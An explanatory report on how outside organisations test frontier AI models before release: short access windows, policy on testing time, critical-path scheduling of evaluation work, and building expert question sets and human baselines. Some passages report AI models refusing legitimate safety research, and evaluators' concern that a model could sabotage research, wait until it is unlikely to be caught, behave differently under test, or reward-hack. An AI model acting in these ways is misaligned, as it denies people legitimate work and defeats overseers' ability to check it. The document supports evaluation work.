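# Preparing AI model evaluations before the model is available

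## The testing period before a frontier model is released

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often let outside organisations test a new model before its release. The testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend and would not want. They usually have little time. In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Anthropic published the institute's summary in the model's system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

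AISI's staff focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. The staff noted that their test could miss a model that sabotaged research extremely rarely, waited until it was confident of escaping notice, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. More days of testing would have done little about the last problem. They also noted that they had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not examined other ways the model could cause harm. More time or preparation would probably have helped with both.

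AISI could do this much in three days because it had already tried its methods on three earlier Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which the model plays a research assistant in a simulated AI lab and the testers watch for sabotage. A team can run an existing test of this kind in three days and compare the results with those of older models, but it could hardly design and debug a new one in that time.

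### What a pre-release evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Tendencies are harder to establish. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to write malicious code by asking it for some, but a model that is willing to deceive its users may do so only when it has an opportunity and a reason. Developers use evidence from evaluations before release to decide whether to release the model, when, and with which safeguards. The review window is the time between the evaluators' first access to the model and that decision.

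External evaluators include government bodies, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and independent organisations. The independent organisations include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. None of these evaluators can block a release, and they depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay all of them regardless of the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. METR declines payment for this work but accepts access and free use of the models. METR (2026)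 discloses at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June 2026, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

Outside review can take forms other than running tests. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the large labs could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI instead asked external assessors to criticise its methods over several weeks. For GPT-5, it also invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. This report mainly covers evaluations that outsiders run themselves, because a lack of time harms those most.

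Such evaluations use a fairly standard set of materials. The simplest, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, is a list of questions with known answers, usually from experts in the field. Agent environments, such as AISI's simulated lab, are more elaborate. Each is a computer system with tools, a task and a scoring method, in which the model acts over many steps. The model uses the tools through a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

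A score on either kind of test means little without a comparison, so evaluators collect human baselines, which are data on how well people do the same tasks or how long they take. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on these baselines. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled humans.

Evaluators also have to measure the model's full ability. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring it out, and a careless search can make a dangerous model look harmless. Safety training also interferes, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. For this reason, OpenAI gave testers in cybersecurity and biology versions of GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures. The version tested is often a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, and the developer may keep changing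 the model afterwards. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and confirmed only later that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

### The record of access periods

Developers and evaluators publish the length of these reviews irregularly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists what they had disclosed up to the spring of 2026. An AI model did the research for the list, and a human spot-checked it. Other sources support several of the entries. METR also gives a week for GPT-4.5, and says it got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) confirms the short review of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table's last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Where the table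 cites only miclchen, the figure relies on the list's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
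| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of evaluation; access four weeks before release | METR; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
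| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | eWeek |

For later models, developers have named some evaluators but do not appear to have published how long the testing lasted. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic mentions METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1.

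Testing periods have not shortened steadily. METR's grew from 6 and 12 days in 2024 to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then dropped to two weeks. AISI's periods with Claude models went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days. The table is weak evidence of any trend because it covers few reviews, from only a few pairs of developer and evaluator, and many other reviews have no published length. It is better evidence that testing periods usually last one to three weeks.

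Even these figures overstate the time that evaluators had for testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards), according to a passage that miclchen quotes. This is only a minimum, but it shows how much shorter testing time can be than access time. Weekends and the need to report before the developer decides account for part of the gap. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had four weeks of access before release, but only about three weeks of its work could inform OpenAI's decision.

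The model may also change during the review, and evaluators must then decide which results to repeat. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, and in the end gave no formal assessment. Limits on access can also slow testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes testers who share a single connection to the model with other organisations, under a cap on its use. They reach the cap quickly and cannot run large evaluations before the release, however long the testing period is.

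Developers can save testers some of this time by providing documentation. When OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, it included a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent. It also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used before. Such documents let evaluators spend less time learning how to connect the model to their own software or asking for basic facts.

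### Rules on testing time

The clearest published figure for testing time comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Its appendix on resources for evaluation, as quoted by miclchen, treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on the minimum conditions for external evaluations, also describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation, but for substantially novel systems. An evaluator checking a minor update could meet AEF-1 with less time.

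In the table, only GPT-5's testing period reaches twenty business days (four working weeks), and only if counted up to the day before release. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of that. A period shorter than twenty business days does not prove a breach of the Code, because that figure applies only to "most" cases. Charnock and colleagues also note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice.

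Longer reviews require the developer to assign staff to oversee the work and may delay the release, which explains some of the resistance to them. But Charnock and colleagues argue that the extra time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, debug them, run them again and adapt them to what they find. Some of this work clearly requires the new model, but debugging often does not, so a figure of 20 days that includes it might be longer than a well-prepared evaluator needs.

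The United States took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, describes a voluntary security review before public release, with a window that the White House cut from a proposed 90 days to 30. However, under the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the federal government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations chosen for early access. The Federation of American Scientists reads the provision the same way in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The review can therefore be shorter than 30 days, and the period ends at the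 first release to partners, which may come well before the public can use the model.

The provision applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It gives independent evaluators no access, and the order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence. Officials had 60 days to turn the provision into a working framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in early August that they had met the deadline. But the White House had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the order's 30 days.

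In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to AISI. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, as Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

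While the request was in effect, the two reviews had to happen one after the other. If the release date stays fixed, each day the first government takes leaves the second with one day less, and AISI had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Tests after release can still find problems, but, as eWeek notes, they come too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. Anthropic had made such changes in response to findings from earlier tests.

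### Testers' accounts from 2026

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or their models, and the table can't be used to check their claim because the published durations stop in April. Charnock and colleagues had written in January that evaluators still tended to receive "days rather than weeks", though they noted that some recent reviews had been longer. Short windows were common in 2026 according to both accounts, but it is less certain whether they had become more common since 2024.

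Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to the fact that access is voluntary. Companies choose to give access to their private models, Chan told Axios, and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator can ask for another two weeks but has little power to insist. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants external testing to take place during training because he thinks a capable misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. That would give evaluators more time, but it would still require the developer's consent.

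Preparation is the part of an evaluation that evaluators control. AISI needed Opus 4.6 to learn how the model would behave, but not to write the scenarios or build the simulated lab. It could also collect comparison results from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 once Anthropic had released them. When a review lasts only days, it matters a good deal which parts of the work the evaluators could have finished before their access began.

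## Which assessment steps need the model and which do not

Starting a job early shortens a project only if the finishing date depends on that job. James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, found a systematic way to identify such jobs while trying to schedule chemical plant construction. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates their work from December 1956 to February 1959. Evaluators can use the same method to identify which of their own work is worth finishing before a new model arrives.

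### The critical path

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) treats a project as a set of jobs, each with a duration and a list of jobs that must finish before it can start. The critical path is the chain of dependent jobs with the longest total duration, which is the shortest time in which the project can finish. Kelley and Walker first called it the "main chain", and the term "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a similar method created at about the same time for the US Navy's Polaris missile programme.

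A planner finds the critical path by working forwards through the jobs to get each one's earliest start, then backwards from the project's finishing date to get each one's latest finish. A job's float is the time between the two, minus the job's duration. A job with no float is critical, and a day's delay to it delays the whole project by a day.

Suppose an evaluation team gets access to a model at the start of a review and must complete five steps. The durations here are invented. A transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did during a test.

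| Step | Working days | Must follow | Earliest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the model to the test software | 2 | Nothing | Day 0 | Day 2 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 3 | Connection | Day 2 | Day 5 | 0 |
| Test runs | 2 | Elicitation | Day 5 | Day 7 | 0 |
| Write a guide to marking transcripts | 4 | Nothing | Day 0 | Day 7 | 3 |
| Mark transcripts and report | 3 | Runs and guide | Day 7 | Day 10 | 0 |

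Connection, elicitation, runs and marking happen in sequence and take ten days in total, while the guide is written in parallel. If the guide's writer finishes in one day instead of four, the report is still due on day ten, because marking can't begin until the runs end on day seven. Cutting elicitation from three days to two brings the report forward to day nine. Once connection, elicitation and runs take only four days in total, the guide takes as long as they do, so marking can't start any earlier unless the team shortens both.

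In the first large test of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Kelley and Walker calculated that DuPont could finish two months sooner than planned at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1% more in direct costs. The usual response to a late project, which Walker later called "commonplace and stupid", had been to put more people on every job.

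The calculation assumes enough people to work on several jobs at once. On one DuPont project, the schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to the smaller crew lengthened the critical path by about 20%. A small evaluation team can have the same problem. If one engineer has to connect the model, do the elicitation and write the guide, the engineer can write only half the guide while the tests run, and the report is delayed to day twelve. Writing the guide before access would then save two days, although the calculation gave it three days of float.

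Another of DuPont's early tests resembles a model review more closely. Its Louisville works made a self-detonating chemical used to produce synthetic rubber, so staff could do maintenance only while production was stopped. Nobody knew what a reactor needed until someone opened it, but most of the jobs came up at every shutdown, and most of the others had at least a 90% chance of coming up. The planners prepared a library of typical schedules, usually fewer than twelve, and chose the closest one before each shutdown. They fitted unexpected jobs into the float. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, which Kelley and Walker attribute mainly to better analysis.

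Evaluators can't count on anything like 90%, because a new model may do things that no earlier model did, whereas the next shutdown involves the same reactor.

### A test for each step

Evaluators can decide which steps to do before the review window by asking whether they could finish each one without the new model. If they could, the step is model-independent. A step is rehearsable if it needs the new model but evaluators could write down the procedure now and practise it on an earlier one. A step is model-dependent if its content depends on what the new model does. Evaluators can reserve people and time for model-dependent steps, but they can't yet say what those people will do.

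*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff measure a new model, which involves all three kinds of work. The tasks and the times people needed for them already exist. Staff first connect the model, which for an unreleased one means setting up access controls and debugging unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. They then do elicitation on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next they run each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and people then look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Several reviewers check the suspicious runs and settle the final scores.

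In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. This is partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks, or the tasks themselves need repair, and staff have to restart runs. More computing power would do little to shorten these delays. A full rehearsal on an older model could catch some of the faults beforehand.

The table below applies the test to eleven steps of a full assessment. Few steps belong entirely to one class, so the second column gives the class of the main part of the work.

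| Step | Class | What evaluators can do before access | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling: working out who could cause harm with a model, and how | Model-independent | Describe the attackers and each stage of an attack | Revision, if the model can do more than they assumed |
| Question writing | Model-independent | Write the questions, check them and try them on older models | Removing faults that the new model exposes |
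| Environment building | Model-independent | Build the tools, tasks and scoring, and debug them with older models | Repairing faults that the new model exposes |
| Human baselines | Model-independent | Collect people's scores and times | Nothing, unless the tasks change |
| Legal and security agreements | Model-independent | Agree standard terms with the developer | Terms particular to this model |
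| Access set-up | Rehearsable | Practise on the developer's current models | Connecting the model and debugging its interface |
| Elicitation | Model-dependent | Collect scaffolds, prompts and practice tasks | Finding what suits this model |
| Runs | Rehearsable | Run the full set on an older model | Running it on the new one |
| Transcript review | Rehearsable | Train reviewers and tune the software on old transcripts | Reading the new transcripts and correcting scores |
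| Follow-up experiments | Model-dependent | Reserve experts and keep environments easy to change | Choosing, designing and running the experiments |
| Written judgement | Model-dependent | Draft an outline | Weighing the results |

Human baselines are the clearest case of model-independent work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers used skilled people to estimate how long each of 170 tasks takes, then compared 12 models from 2019 to 2025 against those times. They needed none of the 12 models to collect them. (Trials of how much a model helps people with a task are another matter, since one group has to use the model.)

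Legal and security agreements depend more on the developer than on the model. They include non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules for how evaluators may use their access. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) match kinds of access to security risks, propose technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assign responsibility for each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. But they found no common framework for describing levels of access. Without one, an evaluator may have to negotiate terms separately with each developer. An agreement from the last review would save time on the next if the evaluator wants the same access. A request to see the model's internal workings, for example, raises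 security questions that an agreement about sending it prompts may not cover.

Evaluators cannot fully rehearse elicitation before they have the model, because settings that suited the last model can badly understate what the next one can do. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, a Princeton test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it, replacing the Princeton team's scaffold with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model did far better, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand, and the team declared the test solved. Evaluators who had rehearsed only with the old scaffold would have reported much weaker performance.

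Follow-up experiments have to wait for earlier results, which determine what to test next. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes automated question sets as broad but shallow. AISI's staff use the results to decide where to direct the experts who then probe the model by hand. AISI can recruit those experts months ahead, but it can't brief them fully until the automated results are in, so each day of delay in the automated testing also delays the experts' work by a day.

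The written judgement comes last, so a delay in any critical step leaves less time for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has a criterion on this time. For full credit, a developer must state at least roughly how long its safety teams had to interpret the results before deployment. According to the standard, a few hours or days is a sign of hurried risk management. The criterion concerns the developer's own staff, but external evaluators who finish their runs the night before a deadline have the same problem.

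### Cases that are hard to classify

Evaluators can set the difficulty of a test before the new model is available by trying the test on an older one. They need this trial because a test can't distinguish between models if they all answer every question correctly, or none. However, evaluators may fit the test too closely to the older model. AISI's staff compared models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Questions of medium difficulty for the 2021 models would probably have been too easy for the 2023 models. Evaluators should therefore keep some questions that every current model fails, provided that experts have confirmed the answers.

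METR measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task, which doesn't require a model. The hardest tasks can still turn out to be too easy for the model. Most tasks used for the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR has had to build longer ones. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

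Automatic graders, the programs that mark the model's answers, are harder to classify as needing the model or not. A grader may reject a correct answer because its writer did not expect the format or method. Testing it on older models is a weak check for this, because models that fail most tasks produce few correct answers for it to reject. Evaluators can improve the check by also running the grader on experts' solutions, in as many styles as they can collect.

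They can find many faults in this way before access begins. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding ability, are broken. Its staff combined automated screening with an audit by AI agents and people, none of which required access to another company's unreleased model. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) recounts that many of the 2,294 problems in an earlier test, SWE-bench, were underspecified or impossible to solve, and that producing a sound version took many skilled software engineers, who checked each problem by hand. Most of the work of building and repairing a grader therefore doesn't require the new model. But someone should mark a sample of the new model's answers by hand during the review, in case it solves tasks in a way that no expert or older model had tried.

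A threat model can go out of date because it assumes the AI can do too little. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, AISI and METR presented an experiment in which an AI agent tried to steal a volunteer student's login details by email. The agent researched the student accurately and drafted the message, but failed to finish setting up an email account or build a convincing fake website. A threat model based on that result would assume that a human criminal handles the technical steps, and its tests would measure how much the AI helps that person. If a later model could carry out the whole attack alone, the number of criminals would no longer limit the number of attacks, and those tests would miss the change.

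Evaluators can prepare for this much as the Louisville planners did, by writing several versions in advance. Each version would assume the model can complete more of the attack unaided than the one before, and would list the tests to run in that case. The team could then pick a version once the first results arrived. This works for stages of an attack that the team has already listed. If the model had an unforeseen route to harm, the team would still have new work to do during the review window, and Apollo Research expects the range of abilities that tests must cover to grow as models improve.

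For a safety argument, meaning a structured case that a model is safe enough to release, it is easier to separate the work that needs the model from the work that doesn't. Before access, the team can write down the claims and the evidence each would need. For example, the claim that the model can't help a novice make a weapon might need evidence that the model failed certain tests and that the elicitation was thorough. The team needs the model to gather both pieces of evidence. If the model can do the tested tasks, the claim is false and the team needs a different argument, perhaps one about safeguards, which is also worth outlining before access.

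Apollo's staff found even their own results hard to interpret after testing o1-preview in 2024. They gave three reasons: the field had few clear thresholds for dangerous ability, the evidence could be insufficient or hard to interpret, and they could not be sure they had brought out everything the model could do. Evaluators can work on thresholds in advance and reduce the evidence problem by planning for more data, but the doubt about elicitation remains until they have the model.

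### Elapsed time, labour and cost

Doing work before the review starts shortens the review but doesn't reduce the total amount of work. If four people each spend five days writing questions at the same time, the work takes five days of elapsed time and twenty days of labour. Doing it a month before access to the model removes those five days from the review, but the organisation still pays for all twenty days of labour, as well as computing, experts' fees and other expenses.

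Apollo Research says that a single set of high-quality evaluations can occupy a small team full time for several months, and that running the evaluations is often only a small fraction of the total effort and cost, "e.g. 10%". That figure is a rough illustration from one organisation. Some of the other 90% presumably goes into interpreting results, which can't be done before the model is available.

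The distinction also matters for Charnock and colleagues' argument for longer reviews. They assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer review also means more hours of expert work. An evaluator could do some of that extra work before the model is available, particularly designing methods. But repeating a failed test on the new model takes days of access to it.

Preparation can even raise the total cost. An evaluator that builds a test for a model and then gets no access, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1, has paid for work it can't use before that model's release. Evaluators also have to repair and replace older tests as models improve. Reusing a test offsets some of this cost by spreading it over every model the evaluator later examines. But evaluators need the money before anyone knows which models those will be, so Apollo Research recommends that funders pay for building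 evaluations as well as running them.

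## Writing expert questions and collecting human comparison data in advance

Making sure the answers are right is the slow part of preparing expert questions. For example, few people know enough to check the answer to a hard virology question, and those who do often disagree.

Much of the current method comes from three question sets. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. These sets are now more useful as examples of method than as tests of new models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond, the most strictly filtered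 part of GPQA, before testers counted its refusals as failures.

### Making a question set

The work starts with a threat model, because a hard question may have nothing to do with danger. In a call for proposals for new tests of AI agents, open until at least April 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that are bottlenecks for someone trying to cause a catastrophe and that resemble the work of human professionals. The Virology Capabilities Test fits this description fairly well. It asks about practical laboratory know-how, without which someone who can read published protocols may still fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* has no threat model, so although a high score shows that a model knows a great deal, evaluators can't tell which attack the model would make easier.

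Next, evaluators recruit question writers. GPQA hired 61 contractors who had doctorates or were studying for them, and paid bonuses for questions that other experts answered correctly and non-experts got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam instead held an open competition with $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 people contributed questions to the final set. The prizes averaged only $200 per published question, partly because most submissions earned nothing.

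Writers also need to know whether a question is hard enough. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, software tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent human reviewers the ones that the models failed. Of about 70,000 attempted submissions, 13,000 reached the reviewers, and 2,500 ended up in the published set.

Other experts then try to solve the questions. For GPQA, an expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the new version. Experts got 65% right. Some of their wrong answers were mistakes they recognised after reading the writer's explanation, and leaving those out raises the figure to 74%. For the other wrong answers, it is hard to tell whether the expert or the answer key was wrong.

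GPQA also gave each question to three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Their score shows how well non-experts can find the answers online, which an expert's score can't. If they could find them, a model that answered correctly would add little to what a search engine already offers.

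Strict marking can make expert scores look oddly low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists with web access averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of them. An answer counts only if it picks out every true statement in a list and no false ones, so a virologist who is right about most of the list still gets no credit. The same rule applied to o3, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show that o3 would be twice as useful in a laboratory.

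### Choosing the people for a baseline

A human baseline should come from people who have not seen the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of short puzzles that people find easy and models may not, followed this rule. Four people attempted each of 315 puzzles, and none of them had written or reviewed it. They got 80.3% right. The makers then removed the 20.3% of puzzles that fewer than three of the four had solved, and cut the set further to 136. The same people got 90.8% right on those 136.

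People score better on the final set largely because their own answers decided which puzzles stayed in it. Accuracy on all 251 puzzles that passed the three-out-of-four rule is also 90.8%, so the later cut did not change the score. A new group would probably score somewhat lower. GPQA Diamond has the same problem because it consists of questions that the checking experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI later recruited new experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7%. Evaluators who want to claim that a model has passed human experts should recruit a second group like this, which they can do long before the model arrives.

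Flawed questions can distort the comparison too. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests knowledge of British public health guidance, people checked 800 questions and marked a question as invalid if, for example, it was ambiguous or one of the wrong options was clearly better than the official answer. Then 600 of the 800, including invalid ones, were divided among five test takers who had not checked them. Removing the invalid questions would have given people an unfair advantage over the models, because the full test contained invalid questions as well.

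The last step is to hold some questions back from publication, in case the published ones leak into training data. Open Philanthropy asked for private questions that are representative of the whole set, and for a comparison of scores on the public and private questions. Phan and colleagues also kept a private set. Evaluators can choose the private questions at random once revision is finished, but they have to check them and collect human baselines for them as carefully as for the rest.

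### Errors found after publication

*Humanity's Last Exam* weakened its review by not requiring reviewers to verify a writer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the biology and chemistry questions and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues found in their own audit that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% when they relied on a single reviewer's verdict, which probably explains much of the gap between the two audits.

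The difficulty filter had made such errors more common. A model that knows the right answer will fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so the filter lets nearly all of these questions through and removes most of the sound ones. If one in twenty of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, those 3,500 would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. Any set that keeps only the questions current models get wrong has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve because fewer sound questions survive.

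*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and another group of experts decided whether to keep it. Only 668 passed unchanged. If a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 uncertain.

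Nearly three quarters of the questions were repaired or remained uncertain, but not all of them had false answers. Some of the repaired questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain ones came from fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the team had no reliable way to check the answer. Even so, the repairs raised models' scores by seven to ten percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% on the whole set, and from 14% to 52% on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of this gain may be artificial. Human experts made the final decisions, but models helped to flag faults and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers could lean towards the answers models tend to give.

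Errors like these make a test of dangerous knowledge falsely reassuring. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 82%, and a model close to a danger threshold may appear safely below it. Evaluators who find the errors during a review have to correct the key and rescore both the model and the human baseline, with little time for experts to debate the right answers.

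### Why money does not remove the lead time

Makers of question sets rarely publish how long the work took. IntuitionLabs dates the launch of *Humanity's Last Exam* to September 2024, and the paper came out in January 2025, so a large competition with a fairly quick review took about four months. The thorough check by Zhai and colleagues appeared a year after the paper. Open Philanthropy expected to fund projects lasting six months to two years, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million, but it was asking for agent tests and research on evaluation methods, which can take longer than writing questions. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that the UK institute's first sets of evaluations took thousands of hours of work.

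Checking takes up a lot of this time. In GPQA's non-expert step alone, three people spent at least half an hour on each of 448 questions, which comes to more than 670 hours. Reading the 13,000 questions submitted to *Humanity's Last Exam* once, at five minutes each, would take about 1,100 hours. At an hour each, it would take one person more than six years. The puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* took people only a minute or two each, and all 1,260 attempts together probably took about a week of one person's working time.

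The team can pay more people to share these hours, but a second expert still can't check a revision before the writer has made it. Suppose a schedule allows four weeks for recruitment, three for writing, two for the first expert check, one for revision, and two each for the second check, the non-expert test and the baseline, for a total of 16 weeks. Hiring twice as many writers would save at most a week and a half. Doubling the staff at every step after recruitment could cut the total to ten weeks if recruitment still took only four. But the team would have to find twice as many specialists, and in a small field that would make recruitment take longer.

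Keeping the baseline trustworthy makes the shortage of experts worse, because an expert who has written or reviewed a question can't also be tested on it. If a speciality has thirty willing people and a team uses ten as writers and ten as reviewers, only ten are left for the baseline, unless the team divides the questions so that each person writes some and is tested on others. Higher pay may persuade a few more people to join, but it can't quickly increase the number of virologists. It can also attract far more questions than anyone can check properly, as happened in the competition for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

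Software can write some of the questions. *Healthy LLMs?* used it to generate more than 8,000 questions from government documents, and people checked a tenth of them. This works well when a document contains the answer. For questions about unwritten laboratory skills, no such document exists, and a model that could reliably supply the answers would already have the ability the evaluators want to detect. Models are more useful for finding suspect questions, such as those where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, though an expert still has to decide which answer is correct.

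### Trials of uplift

Question scores measure what a model knows. Uplift is how much a model improves people's performance, and measuring it takes a trial with human participants. Ilott and Leung compare the UK institute's uplift studies to randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to receive a treatment or not. The institute picks people who resemble the likely users, such as novices or computer science students, and measures whether AI helps them complete potentially harmful tasks.

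Evaluators can prepare much of such a trial before a new model is available. They can write the tasks and the marking scheme, try them on a few volunteers and work out how many participants they need. They can apply for ethics approval with a protocol that doesn't name the model, though a committee may want to review it again if participants will use a version without safeguards. They can also recruit and screen participants, and test the groups that use no AI or an older model, but the group that uses the new model has to wait for access.

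Whether a human trial fits into the access period depends on the length of the task. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used them to test the model on five tasks. A trial in which each person works for a day could fit into that time if the participants were ready to start and the developer let them use the model, but one in which novices spend weeks at a laboratory bench could not. Recruiting early is difficult because evaluators seldom know the access date far in advance and people with jobs can't stay on call for months.

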